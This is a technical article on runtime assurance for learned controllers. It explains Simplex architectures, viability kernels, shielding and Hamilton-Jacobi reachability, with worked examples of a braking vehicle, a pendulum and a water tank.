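# Reachability and invariant-set methods for deciding when a safety controller must take over from a learned controller

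## The takeover problem and its basic concepts

Runtime assurance is a branch of control engineering concerned with running a machine under a controller whose safety nobody has proved. The machine, which may be a vehicle, an aircraft or a chemical reactor, is called the plant. A learned controller, typically a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), commands the plant most of the time because it performs well. A safety controller, simpler and usually less efficient, can replace it when necessary. A monitor selects which controller's command reaches the plant at every moment. The takeover problem is to find the latest moment at which the monitor can hand control to the safety controller and still keep the plant safe.

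The literature also calls the learned controller the advanced, nominal, primary or high-performance controller; the safety controller the baseline, backup, fallback or high-assurance controller; and the monitor the decision module or switching logic. The unverified controller need not be a neural network. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the infusion pump must still be safe.

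A small example shows most of the difficulties. A vehicle drives at v metres per second straight towards a stationary obstacle d metres away. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s², and its engine can speed it up at up to 3 m/s². The learned controller drives the vehicle, and the safety controller applies the brakes.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing, the obvious alternative to a monitor, cannot establish trust in a learned controller in open environments such as road traffic. Dangerous situations there form a long tail of rare cases, and the paper cites estimates that reaching an acceptance rate common in automated driving would take hundreds of millions of test miles. Such numbers follow from basic statistics. If a controller completes n independent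 trials without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one failure per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a failure, driven in conditions that match later use. If the network is retrained, the testing arguably has to start again.

More test miles would still leave gaps, because nobody can list in advance every situation a vehicle should handle. The training data tend to miss the same situations as the test plan, since edge cases are rare and expensive to collect. Conditions also change after data collection ends. As Hess and colleagues also point out, a deep network has no readable logic that an engineer could inspect instead of testing it.

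The training method does not supply the missing proof either. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the main families of learning methods by the guarantees they give for the closed loop, meaning the plant and controller running together. The entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from interaction without knowledge of the plant's dynamics, is "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from something added to the controller.

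### The Simplex architecture

The best-known takeover architecture, Simplex, predates today's neural-network controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute so that engineers could replace control software while the plant keeps running, and they describe it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Factories held on to outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the line. The standard defence against faults was to run identical copies that vote, but this made upgrades harder. The old copies outvote the new ones if engineers upgrade only a minority, and a bug in the new version makes the system fail if they upgrade the majority.

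Simplex drops the requirement that the copies agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both respect the same safety constraints on the plant, and a trusted safety unit takes over when the new software violates them. In a demonstration, the developers balanced an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to rewrite its control software while it was running, with any bugs they liked. According to the report, control performance could improve but never degrade. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the same scheme to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

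Lui Sha gave the idea its general form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's thesis under Sha, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify Bubble Sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a much faster program. They run the fast program under a timer and let it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. They then run a quick check that the output is in order. If it is not, or if the program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

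Control is harder than sorting because a program cannot tell from a steering command alone whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the resulting state would still lie within the region that the simple controller can handle. If so, the command goes through, even if nobody knows whether it was a good one. His example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and elaborate. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope. The safety controller can be even simpler. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

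The Simplex design is still in use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents it as an option for real-time systems with little computing power. Like Sha, the paper identifies the difficulty as describing the region from which the safety controller can recover, because a safe switching rule can be only as good as that description.

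### The braking boundary

Checking only that nothing has gone wrong so far is a useless way to decide whether the learned controller can continue, as a short calculation shows. For the vehicle, this check would be d > 0, meaning that it has not hit the obstacle.

Under full braking the speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so the vehicle stops after v/5 seconds. Its average speed on the way down is v/2. The stopping distance is the product of the two, and the vehicle can avoid the obstacle exactly when

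d ≥ v²/(2·5).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the right-hand side is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the vehicle is 35 metres from the obstacle at the same speed, no command within its limits can prevent a collision. Full braking over 35 metres reduces v² by only 2·5·35 = 350, from 400 to 50, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, 2.6 seconds later. A monitor that waited for evidence of failure would act too late, because braking had to begin by the 40-metre mark.

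Most physical systems have such states. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, mention a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, use a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already be bound to leave it. Distance to failure is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. Sha and colleagues illustrated the safety margin with the shortest distance to the edge of a cliff, which works for someone standing still. For the vehicle, 35 metres is ample at 10 m/s, where stopping takes 10 metres, but too short to stop in at 20 m/s.

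### States, sets and invariance

Control theory uses sets of states to make the boundary precise and to extend the idea to more complex plants. The state x is a list of quantities that is enough to predict the plant's motion once the commands are known. The input u is the command, and the input limits are the set U of commands that the actuators can carry out. The equation of motion ẋ = f(x, u) gives the rate of change of the state. For the vehicle, x = (d, v), u is the acceleration, and U = [−5, 3]. Its equations of motion are ḋ = −v and v̇ = u, with the brake holding the vehicle once it has stopped.

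The failure set F contains the states that must never occur. For the vehicle, F = {(d, v) : d < 0}, so coming to rest exactly at the obstacle counts as safe. Safety means x(t) ∉ F for all t ≥ 0.

That requirement covers an infinite future, which no monitor can check moment by moment, but invariance reduces it to a check on the current state. A set is forward-invariant under a given controller if the plant, once inside, never leaves while that controller acts. Formally, S is forward-invariant for ẋ = f(x, κ(x)), where κ is the controller, if x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0. If such a set contains no failure state, a plant that is inside it now will stay safe forever under κ.

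A set S is control-invariant if, from every state in S, some permitted sequence of commands keeps the plant in S forever. Formally, for every x(0) ∈ S there is an input signal u(·) such that u(t) ∈ U and x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0. This property depends on whether the actuators are strong enough to keep the plant in S, not on which controller is used.

It is easy to find a control-invariant set that contains no failure states. One example is the set of all parked states, v = 0 and d ≥ 0, because a parked vehicle can stay parked. Hsu and colleagues note that customers may well return a robot that stays safe by not moving, and that some prototype self-driving cars took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. Designers therefore want a large control-invariant set, and a largest one exists.

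This is the viability kernel: all states from which failure can still be avoided. In symbols,

K = {x(0) : some u(·) with values in U gives x(t) ∉ F for all t ≥ 0}.

For the vehicle, the calculation above gives the viability kernel K = {(d, v) : v ≥ 0, d ≥ v²/10}. For most other plants, finding the kernel takes heavy numerical computation. The name comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. The theory studies systems in biology, economics and engineering that must satisfy constraints at every instant. The kernel is its central object, and from any state outside it, every possible evolution eventually violates the constraints. A stricter counterpart, the invariance kernel, contains the states from which all evolutions satisfy the constraints. For the vehicle this set is empty, since even a parked vehicle can accelerate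 into the obstacle, so there is no state from which an arbitrary learned controller could be left unmonitored forever.

A real safety controller may fail to save every state that could be saved. The recoverable set contains the states from which one particular safety controller, written κ_S, avoids failure:

R = {x(0) : x(t) ∉ F for all t ≥ 0 when u = κ_S(x)}.

In the Simplex literature, states outside F are "admissible" and states in R are "recoverable". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) attributes the difference to the plant's inertia, which the safety controller needs time to overcome.

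Checking whether a set is forward-invariant does not require following trajectories to infinity either. A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 needs only the boundary. Describe the set by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, with a gradient ∇h that does not vanish on the boundary. Then the set is forward-invariant under κ if and only if

∇h(x) · f(x, κ(x)) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

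At every boundary point, the motion must point inwards or along the boundary. For the vehicle, h = d − v²/10 is the distance left to the obstacle after braking fully to a stop, and its rate of change is −v − (v/5)u. Full braking, u = −5, makes this rate zero, so the vehicle's state moves along the boundary until the vehicle stops at the obstacle. At 20 m/s, coasting reduces h by 20 metres per second, and full acceleration reduces it by 32. Full braking is therefore the only command that is safe on the boundary, while any command is safe for at least a moment inside it.

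Wabersich and colleagues note that the theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time, which is a problem for digital controllers because they act in discrete periods. The state can be inside the set at one reading and outside it at the next, so a monitor has to predict the state at least one period ahead.

### Four nested sets

The monitor rarely works with K or R themselves. It uses a safe envelope E, a set that somebody has managed to certify and that a computer can check quickly. The sets lie inside one another:

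E ⊆ R ⊆ K ⊆ Fᶜ,

where Fᶜ is the complement of F, all states that are not failures. The outermost inclusion holds because a vehicle doomed to crash may not have crashed yet. R lies inside K because whatever one controller can save is by definition savable. E lies inside R because handing over is pointless in a state that the safety controller cannot rescue.

Suppose the vehicle's safety controller brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² instead of 5, so its stopping distance is v²/8, and the monitor uses a rule of thumb of three seconds of travel, so the envelope is d ≥ 3v. This rule is valid only up to 24 m/s. Above that speed, the stopping distance exceeds 3v, so the envelope must exclude higher speeds.

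| Set | Condition | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Distance needed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement of the failure set, Fᶜ | d ≥ 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
| Viability kernel, K | d ≥ v²/10 | 40 m | 10 m |
| Recoverable set, R | d ≥ v²/8 | 50 m | 12.5 m |
| Safe envelope, E | d ≥ 3v, v ≤ 24 | 60 m | 30 m |

The 40 metres between the first two rows are a physical limit that no monitor can recover. The other gaps are conservatism, meaning intervention in states where none was needed, and they have different remedies. A better safety controller narrows the gap between K and R, and full braking removes it. This is a reason to design the safety controller to recover from as many states as possible. Lecture slides on Sha's article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, recommend well-understood classical controllers that maximise the stability envelope at the expense of performance. The gap between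 R and E comes from the certification method. It is 10 metres at 20 m/s and 17.5 metres at 10 m/s, so a rule that looks reasonable at one speed can be overly conservative at another. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe how this gap arises in formal verification, where conservative approximation errors accumulate and make the certified region smaller than the true one.

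E itself need not be forward-invariant. If the safety controller takes over at 60 metres and 20 m/s, one second of comfortable braking brings the vehicle to 42 metres and 16 m/s. At that speed E requires 48 metres and R requires only 32, so the vehicle has left E but is still well inside R. The guarantee holds as long as the safety controller keeps control while the vehicle is outside E.

### What the monitor has to achieve

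A monitor must never switch to the safety controller too late, and it should switch as seldom as possible. The first requirement matters more, because switching too late results in a collision, while switching unnecessarily wastes time or reduces comfort. The requirements also conflict, because adding a safety margin at the envelope's boundary shrinks the region in which the learned controller may drive as it was trained to.

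A monitor with a switch is one kind of safety filter, a device that sits between the controller and the plant, passes safe commands, and replaces or alters unsafe ones. Some filters switch to the safety controller, and others change the command only as much as safety requires. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle. For each state x, let U_s(x) be the set of commands that keep the next state inside K whatever the disturbances do. The perfect filter passes a command u unchanged if u ∈ U_s(x) and otherwise substitutes a command from U_s(x). They prove that the best performance attainable by any safe controller is also attainable by a controller that ignores safety and runs behind this filter. Designers can therefore build the task controller and the safety filter separately.

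The theorem applies only to the best controller for the filtered plant. It gives no assurance about the performance of a network trained without the filter, which has not learned what happens when the filter overrides it. The perfect filter also requires K, which is too hard to compute for most systems of practical interest, as the same paper acknowledges.

"As seldom as possible" is also ambiguous, because the perfect filter, which waits until the last moment, does not necessarily minimise intervention over a whole journey. Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that minimises the total deviation from the desired commands, the integral of ‖u(t) − u_des(t)‖ over all time, subject to the safety constraints. They approximate it for an inverted pendulum that receives deliberately unsafe commands for six seconds. The ideal filter overrides early and then passes every command from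 1.8 seconds onwards, because it has put the pendulum in a state from which the later commands are safe. This requires advance knowledge of the commands, which a working monitor lacks, so the usual criterion is instead to intervene no earlier than necessary.

### What every guarantee presupposes

A proof that the vehicle never enters F applies to equations that model the vehicle, and whether it carries over to a road depends on whether its assumptions hold there. Hsu and colleagues connect these assumptions with the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is supposed to function safely. In their view, a safety guarantee means that a specified kind of catastrophe does not happen under certain conditions, not that the system is absolutely safe. The vehicle must also start inside the envelope, so the guarantee does not cover one that is switched on 35 metres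 from a wall at 20 m/s.

The first assumption is that the model f describes the plant. If rain cuts the available braking to 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 400/6, or about 67 metres, and a monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² switches to the safety controller about 27 metres too late. Hardware faults have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

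No model is exact, so the designer makes a second assumption, that the model's error is bounded. The equation becomes ẋ = f(x, u, w), where the disturbance w represents wind, wear and modelling error, and W is the bounded set assumed to contain it. A robust guarantee holds for every w in W. The bound is needed because, as Hsu and colleagues observe, some uncertain model fits any record of past behaviour, even if it has to let the disturbance alone determine the next state. Such a model cannot be used to guarantee safety. Where no credible bound exists, designers can assume a probability distribution for w and settle for the probabilistic guarantee P(x(t) ∉ F for all t) ≥ 1 − δ. This permits failures with probability up to δ even when every assumption holds, which may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but is much harder to justify for a car.

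Third, the monitor needs accurate information about the state. Like most of the field, Wabersich and colleagues assume continuous, direct measurement. If a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and its range sensor reports 42 metres when the actual distance is 38, the monitor classifies the state as recoverable even though a crash is already certain.

The last assumption is that the safety controller works, both in its logic and in its execution. On execution, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety controller and the monitor must both run correctly in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system fault that crashes the monitor also removes the protection. Sha therefore asks for proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs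 on time.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what must be proved in advance. Maderbacher and colleagues object that many papers assume a correct safety controller, and argue that Simplex loses all its guarantees unless that controller is formally verified. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that runtime checks can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands. Maderbacher and colleagues' objection is fair against designs that have neither the prior proof nor the runtime check. A design with the check can tolerate an unverified safety controller, but its safety then depends more on the model that the check uses to predict the plant's behavior.

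## Computing the largest possible safe envelope

The largest envelope a monitor could use is the viability kernel K. For the braking vehicle, one line of algebra gave K because full braking is clearly the best command. Most plants have no obvious best command, so a computer has to find K and the best commands together.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

If the plant has finitely many states and moves in steps, a short algorithm finds K exactly. Start with all states outside the failure set F. Delete every state from which no action leads to a state still in the set, and repeat until a complete pass deletes nothing. In symbols, S₀ = Fᶜ and

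Sₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ Sₖ : f(x, u) ∈ Sₖ for some u ∈ U},

where f(x, u) now stands for the next state.

A coarse version of the vehicle is small enough to work through by hand. Its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step the controller picks a next speed v′ that differs from v by at most 1, and the distance d becomes d − v′. The vehicle fails if d < 0. The table gives the smallest distance that remains in the set at each speed.

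| Speed v | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first pass keeps a state with a moving vehicle if the vehicle can take its next step at speed v − 1 without passing the obstacle, which requires d ≥ v − 1. The second pass deletes one more state, speed 3 at distance 2. From that state the vehicle can slow only to speed 2, which brings it to distance 0 at speed 2, a state the first pass deleted. The third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The bound is the sum (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, the distance the vehicle covers while it slows to a stop.

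After k passes, the set contains exactly the states from which the plant can avoid failure for k more steps. Stopping early is dangerous because after one pass, the set still includes a state from which failure within two steps is unavoidable. The algorithm must end, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. No pass removes a member of any control-invariant set outside F, because from each member some action keeps the plant in that set. The final set therefore contains every such set, and it is the largest because it is also control-invariant and outside F.

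The result also determines which commands are safe. A next speed v′ keeps the vehicle in the set exactly when d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. Moving at speed 3 requires a distance of at least 6, speed 2 requires at least 3, and speed 1 requires at least 1. A vehicle at speed 3 and distance 5 must therefore slow down, while at distance 6 it may hold its speed for one more step.

K is exact for the grid model, but the model may not match a real vehicle. A real vehicle that brakes steadily from speed 3 by one unit per step covers 3²/2 = 4.5 units. The model counts only 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, because it reduces the speed before moving the vehicle. Using the higher of the speeds at the start and end of each step gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units. A monitor for a real vehicle would need this cautious version.

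### Safety games and shielding

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, each pass of the deletion algorithm should keep a state only if some action leads back into the set whatever the environment does. Computer scientists call this problem a safety game. One player picks the actions, and the other, the environment, determines everything else. The first player wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The algorithm leaves the winning region, which is the set of all states from which the first player can force a win.

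In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the winning region to protect a reinforcement learner during and after training. The designer writes the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Software translates them into an automaton, a finite-state machine that enters an error state when the plant violates a requirement. The designer also supplies a coarse finite model of the environment. Combining the automaton with this model gives a safety game, and solving the game gives a shield that permits only actions leading to states in the winning region.

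Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learner tries to save heating energy without knowing how consumption depends on the water level. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second would fill the tank to 100. A monitor that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open at 94 litres.

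A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, which is the set U_s(x) of Hsu and colleagues' perfect filter. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The post-posed shield is closer to a takeover monitor because it works even with a finished controller that was trained without it. If training continues behind such a shield, the designer must decide how to score a replaced action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the learner for it or giving it the reward earned by the substitute. Under either rule, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

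Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, some environment consistent with the model could cause a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. This minimum depends on the model, since a coarser model admits more environments and the shield must then block more actions. If the real plant does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the same game construction when the environment is a black box, which makes the quality of the model even more important.

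The size of the game depends on the requirements and the coarse model, not on every detail of the plant, so shielding is attractive for naturally discrete problems. But distance and speed are continuous, and a coarse grid makes the boundary used for takeover decisions less precise.

### The value function

Running the deletion algorithm on a finer grid of distance and speed still locates the boundary only to within one cell, because each cell gets a yes-or-no answer. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability stores a number at every grid point, so interpolation can place the boundary between points. The method grew out of the pursuit games that Rufus Isaacs analysed in the 1960s. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, gave it the form that most later work uses and released software for it.

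The calculation begins with a margin function l(x), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The usual choice is the signed distance to the failure set. For the vehicle, l = d. The value V(x) is the worst margin that the plant will ever meet if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

V(x) = inf_w sup_u inf_{t ≥ 0} l(x(t)).

The innermost infimum takes the worst moment on a trajectory, the supremum takes the best commands, and the outer infimum takes the worst disturbance, which may react to those commands. The safe set is V ≥ 0. Its complement is the backward reachable tube of the failure set, the states from which the plant may enter F despite the best commands. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this tube from a backward reachable set, which contains only the states from which the plant may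 be in F at one specified final time. Safety needs the tube, because a vehicle that crashes after two seconds has failed even if its trajectory is outside F after four. Some papers reverse the sign, including *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), where a positive value means failure.

For the vehicle without disturbance, the best command is full braking and the worst moment is the stop, so

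V(d, v) = d − v²/10.

V is the function h used earlier to test invariance. At 20 m/s, V is 20 metres when the distance is 60 metres and −5 metres when the distance is 35 metres.

The same function with a finite horizon shows how the unsafe region grows. If only the next τ seconds count, full braking covers vτ − 2.5τ² metres in that time, until the vehicle stops. At 20 m/s, the distance needed is

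| Horizon τ | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m |
| 1 s | 17.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m |
| 3 s | 37.5 m |
| 4 s or more | 40 m |

Lengthening the horizon has the same effect as running more passes of the deletion algorithm. The bound rises until the horizon is long enough for the vehicle to stop, and then it stays constant.

### The equation and its solution on a grid

For most plants nobody can write V down, but it satisfies a partial differential equation that a computer can solve. With a horizon that ends at time T, the equation is

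min{ ∂V/∂t + max_{u∈U} min_{w∈W} ∇V · f(x, u, w), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0,

with V(x, T) = l(x). This is the safety version of the variational inequality in Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

The final condition V = l holds because, with no time left, the worst future margin is the present one. The gradient ∇V measures how V changes with each state variable. For the vehicle it is (1, −v/5), so at 20 m/s an extra metre of distance adds one metre to V, and an extra metre per second of speed subtracts four metres. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the plant moves. Taking the maximum over u and the minimum over w gives this rate under the best command and the worst disturbance, which is called the Hamiltonian. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the shrinking horizon.

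The other entry, l − V, is never negative, because the worst margin over the whole horizon cannot exceed the current margin. Since the outer minimum must equal zero, at least one entry is zero at every point. If V = l, the worst moment is the present. If V < l, the worst moment lies ahead, and V stays constant along the trajectory produced by the best commands and the worst disturbance.

Once the horizon is long enough, V usually stops changing, so ∂V/∂t becomes zero. The vehicle's formula satisfies the condition that remains. The Hamiltonian is zero because full braking is the best command and, as the invariance test showed, keeps this function constant. The other term, l − V = v²/10, is never negative, so the minimum is zero.

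Mitchell and colleagues write the equation in an equivalent form in which V can only fall as the horizon grows. If safety were checked only at the final time, the controller's best strategy might be to drive the plant through the failure set and out the other side. To prevent this, their proof adds an imaginary input that lets the opposing player freeze the plant once it has entered the failure set.

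The numerical solution works backwards from the final time:

1. Choose a box of states and spread grid points over it. Set V = l at every point.
2. At each point, estimate ∇V from the values at neighbouring points.
3. Find the best command and the worst disturbance for that gradient. If the dynamics are linear in the command, the best command lies at a limit of its range.
4. Replace V by V + Δt · ∇V · f, or by l if that is smaller.
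5. Repeat from step 2 until V no longer changes.

In the first step of the vehicle computation, V = d does not depend on speed, so braking has no effect on the rate at which V changes. With Δt = 0.1 s, every value at 20 m/s falls by 2 metres. The new V depends on speed, so braking affects every later step, and the next reduction is 1.95 metres. The reductions reach zero after 40 steps and total 41 metres instead of the true 40 because the time steps are coarse.

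This error happens to be on the safe side, but others may not be. Mitchell and colleagues use much more accurate schemes and still warn that the error may have either sign. They mention algorithms from viability theory that guarantee the direction of the error but locate the boundary only to the nearest grid point. The Hamilton-Jacobi method therefore gives a sharper boundary but no proof that it lies on the safe side.

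The size of the error depends on the problem. Mitchell and colleagues compared their solution with an exact one for a problem with three state variables, in which one vehicle pursues another. At about 240,000 points on the boundary, the average error was below 3 per cent of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. They also applied such sets to air traffic control, where a conflict means that two aircraft could come within five nautical miles of each other. In roughly 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

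V can also have kinks where no gradient exists, for instance where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. The schemes approximate the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that remains well defined at such points.

### The least-restrictive rule

Once V is available, the takeover test consists of looking up one number. The monitor interpolates V from the grid and compares it with a small threshold ε. Wabersich and colleagues state the rule for the case without disturbance:

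- if V(x) > ε, pass the learned controller's command, whatever it is, provided that it is within the actuator limits;
- if V(x) ≤ ε, apply the command that maximises ∇V · f.

With disturbances, the second line uses the command that maximises the worst-case rate. Either way, the calculation produces both the envelope and the safety controller. For the vehicle, the optimal command is full braking, and an engineer does not have to propose it. The rule is called least restrictive because it intervenes only on the boundary of K when ε = 0 and V is exact.

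With ε = 1 metre, the vehicle at 20 m/s may accelerate at full power until it is just over 41 metres from the obstacle. The brakes then hold V constant, and the vehicle stops 1 metre short of the obstacle. The threshold has to cover both the numerical error and the motion between checks. Full acceleration at 20 m/s reduces V at 32 metres per second, or by 0.32 metres in a 10-millisecond control cycle, so a threshold of 0.1 metres would be too small even if V were exact.

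For their inverted pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues computed V on a grid of 101 × 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop, and chose ε = 0.02. The resulting Hamilton-Jacobi envelope was much larger than one derived from a stability proof for a conventional linear controller, and it led to fewer interventions under the same unsafe commands. A filter that plans ahead at run time achieved a slightly larger envelope than the Hamilton-Jacobi one, and they attribute the difference to the threshold.

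The rule's weakness is that it switches abruptly. The learned controller runs unrestricted until the last moment, when the safety controller replaces its command with an extreme one. Borquez and colleagues describe the jittery motion that results when the plant hovers near the boundary. Wabersich and colleagues keep the safety controller on for a short minimum time to prevent rapid switching. Both papers discuss smoother filters built on the same V.

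### Who moves first

The order of max and min in the equation can affect the size of the safe set. In "max over u, min over w", the disturbance w may depend on the command u already chosen. In the reverse order, the command may depend on the disturbance, so the safe set is never smaller and may be larger.

For many plants, the order in which the control and the disturbance are chosen makes no difference. Suppose hills and wind add a disturbance w between −1 and 1 m/s² to the vehicle's acceleration, so v̇ = u + w. Because u and w act through separate terms, the best command is −5 m/s² and the worst disturbance is +1 m/s² in either order. The vehicle then slows at 4 m/s², and the safe distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 to 50 metres.

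The order in which the control and the disturbance are chosen matters when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a vehicle with two brake circuits might be able to use only one at a time, while a fault can disable either circuit but not both at once. If the fault can depend on the controller's choice, in the worst case it always disables the circuit in use, so the vehicle never slows down and every moving state is unsafe. If the controller can respond to the fault, it always uses the working circuit and can stop the vehicle from 20 m/s within 40 metres.

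Mitchell and colleagues give the disturbance the advantage by letting it depend on the controller's present and past commands, but not on future ones, a condition called non-anticipative. They would have preferred to model state feedback, since real controllers act on the measured state, but state feedback does not lead as easily to a solvable equation. Their choice can only enlarge the unsafe set. For plants whose terms do not separate, the CMU Intent Lab describes the set as only slightly larger than it would be under state feedback.

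Wind does not react to steering, but the calculation assumes that the disturbance responds to the controller's commands. Bansal and colleagues explain that some possible disturbance will happen to be the worst for the commands chosen, and a guarantee has to cover it. This assumption makes the calculation pessimistic about quantities that change slowly or not at all. For example, the calculation allows a fault to move between brake circuits from one instant to the next, whereas a real broken circuit stays broken and the controller could switch to the other. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment may be excessively pessimistic for such parameters.

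The disturbance's advantage also affects states where V is exactly zero. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show that the failure set should then include its boundary, so that touching the obstacle counts as a failure, and that the safe set is V > 0 rather than V ≥ 0. They also correct the 2005 theorem by adding the condition that the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set.

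Their counterexample is a plant that drifts steadily towards a single forbidden point. Its sideways velocity is the sum of a command between −1 and 1 and a disturbance that is exactly −1 or +1. On a direct collision course the equation gives V = 0, which means unsafe under the old theorem. But the controller can always miss the point by commanding zero until the disturbance has pushed the plant to one side, and then commanding full speed to that side, which the disturbance can at most cancel. Hirsch and colleagues say that such technicalities should not immediately concern practitioners, and a threshold ε > 0 does remove these states from the envelope.

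### The curse of dimensionality

The grid is what limits the method. With 100 points per state variable, each further variable multiplies the number of points by 100.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory at 8 bytes per value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 gigabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |

Computing time grows at least as fast as the number of grid points. The pendulum's 20,301 points took about a minute, and at the same rate 10¹² points would take more than 90 years. Parallel hardware shortens this considerably, but a computer 100 times faster can handle only one more state variable in the same time. This problem is usually called the curse of dimensionality.

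In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables and found four or five slow but feasible. Nearly two decades later, Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at six, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still describes the classical method as confined to low-dimensional systems. Even a rocket that moves only in a vertical plane has six variables: two positions, an angle and their three rates of change. Borquez and colleagues considered a grid unsuitable for it and trained a neural network to approximate V instead. A drone that moves and rotates freely in three dimensions has twelve, and a grid for it would need 10²⁴ points.

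### Decomposition and warm starting

Decomposition replaces one large problem with several small ones. If a plant's six state variables split into three independent pairs, the computation needs three grids of 10⁴ points instead of one with 10¹². Few plants split this cleanly, and how much accuracy is lost depends on how the parts interact.

One way to split a plant is to leave a variable out and treat it as a disturbance. Suppose a vehicle's braking falls from 5 to 3 m/s² as its brakes heat up. Adding brake temperature as a third state makes the grid 100 times larger. Leaving it out keeps the grid small but means assuming hot brakes at all times, so the safe distance at 20 m/s becomes 67 metres even when the brakes are cold. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, developed an early method of this kind, which projects the problem onto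 a few variables at a time. Any projection error enlarges the unsafe set, so the envelope remains safe but may be much too small.

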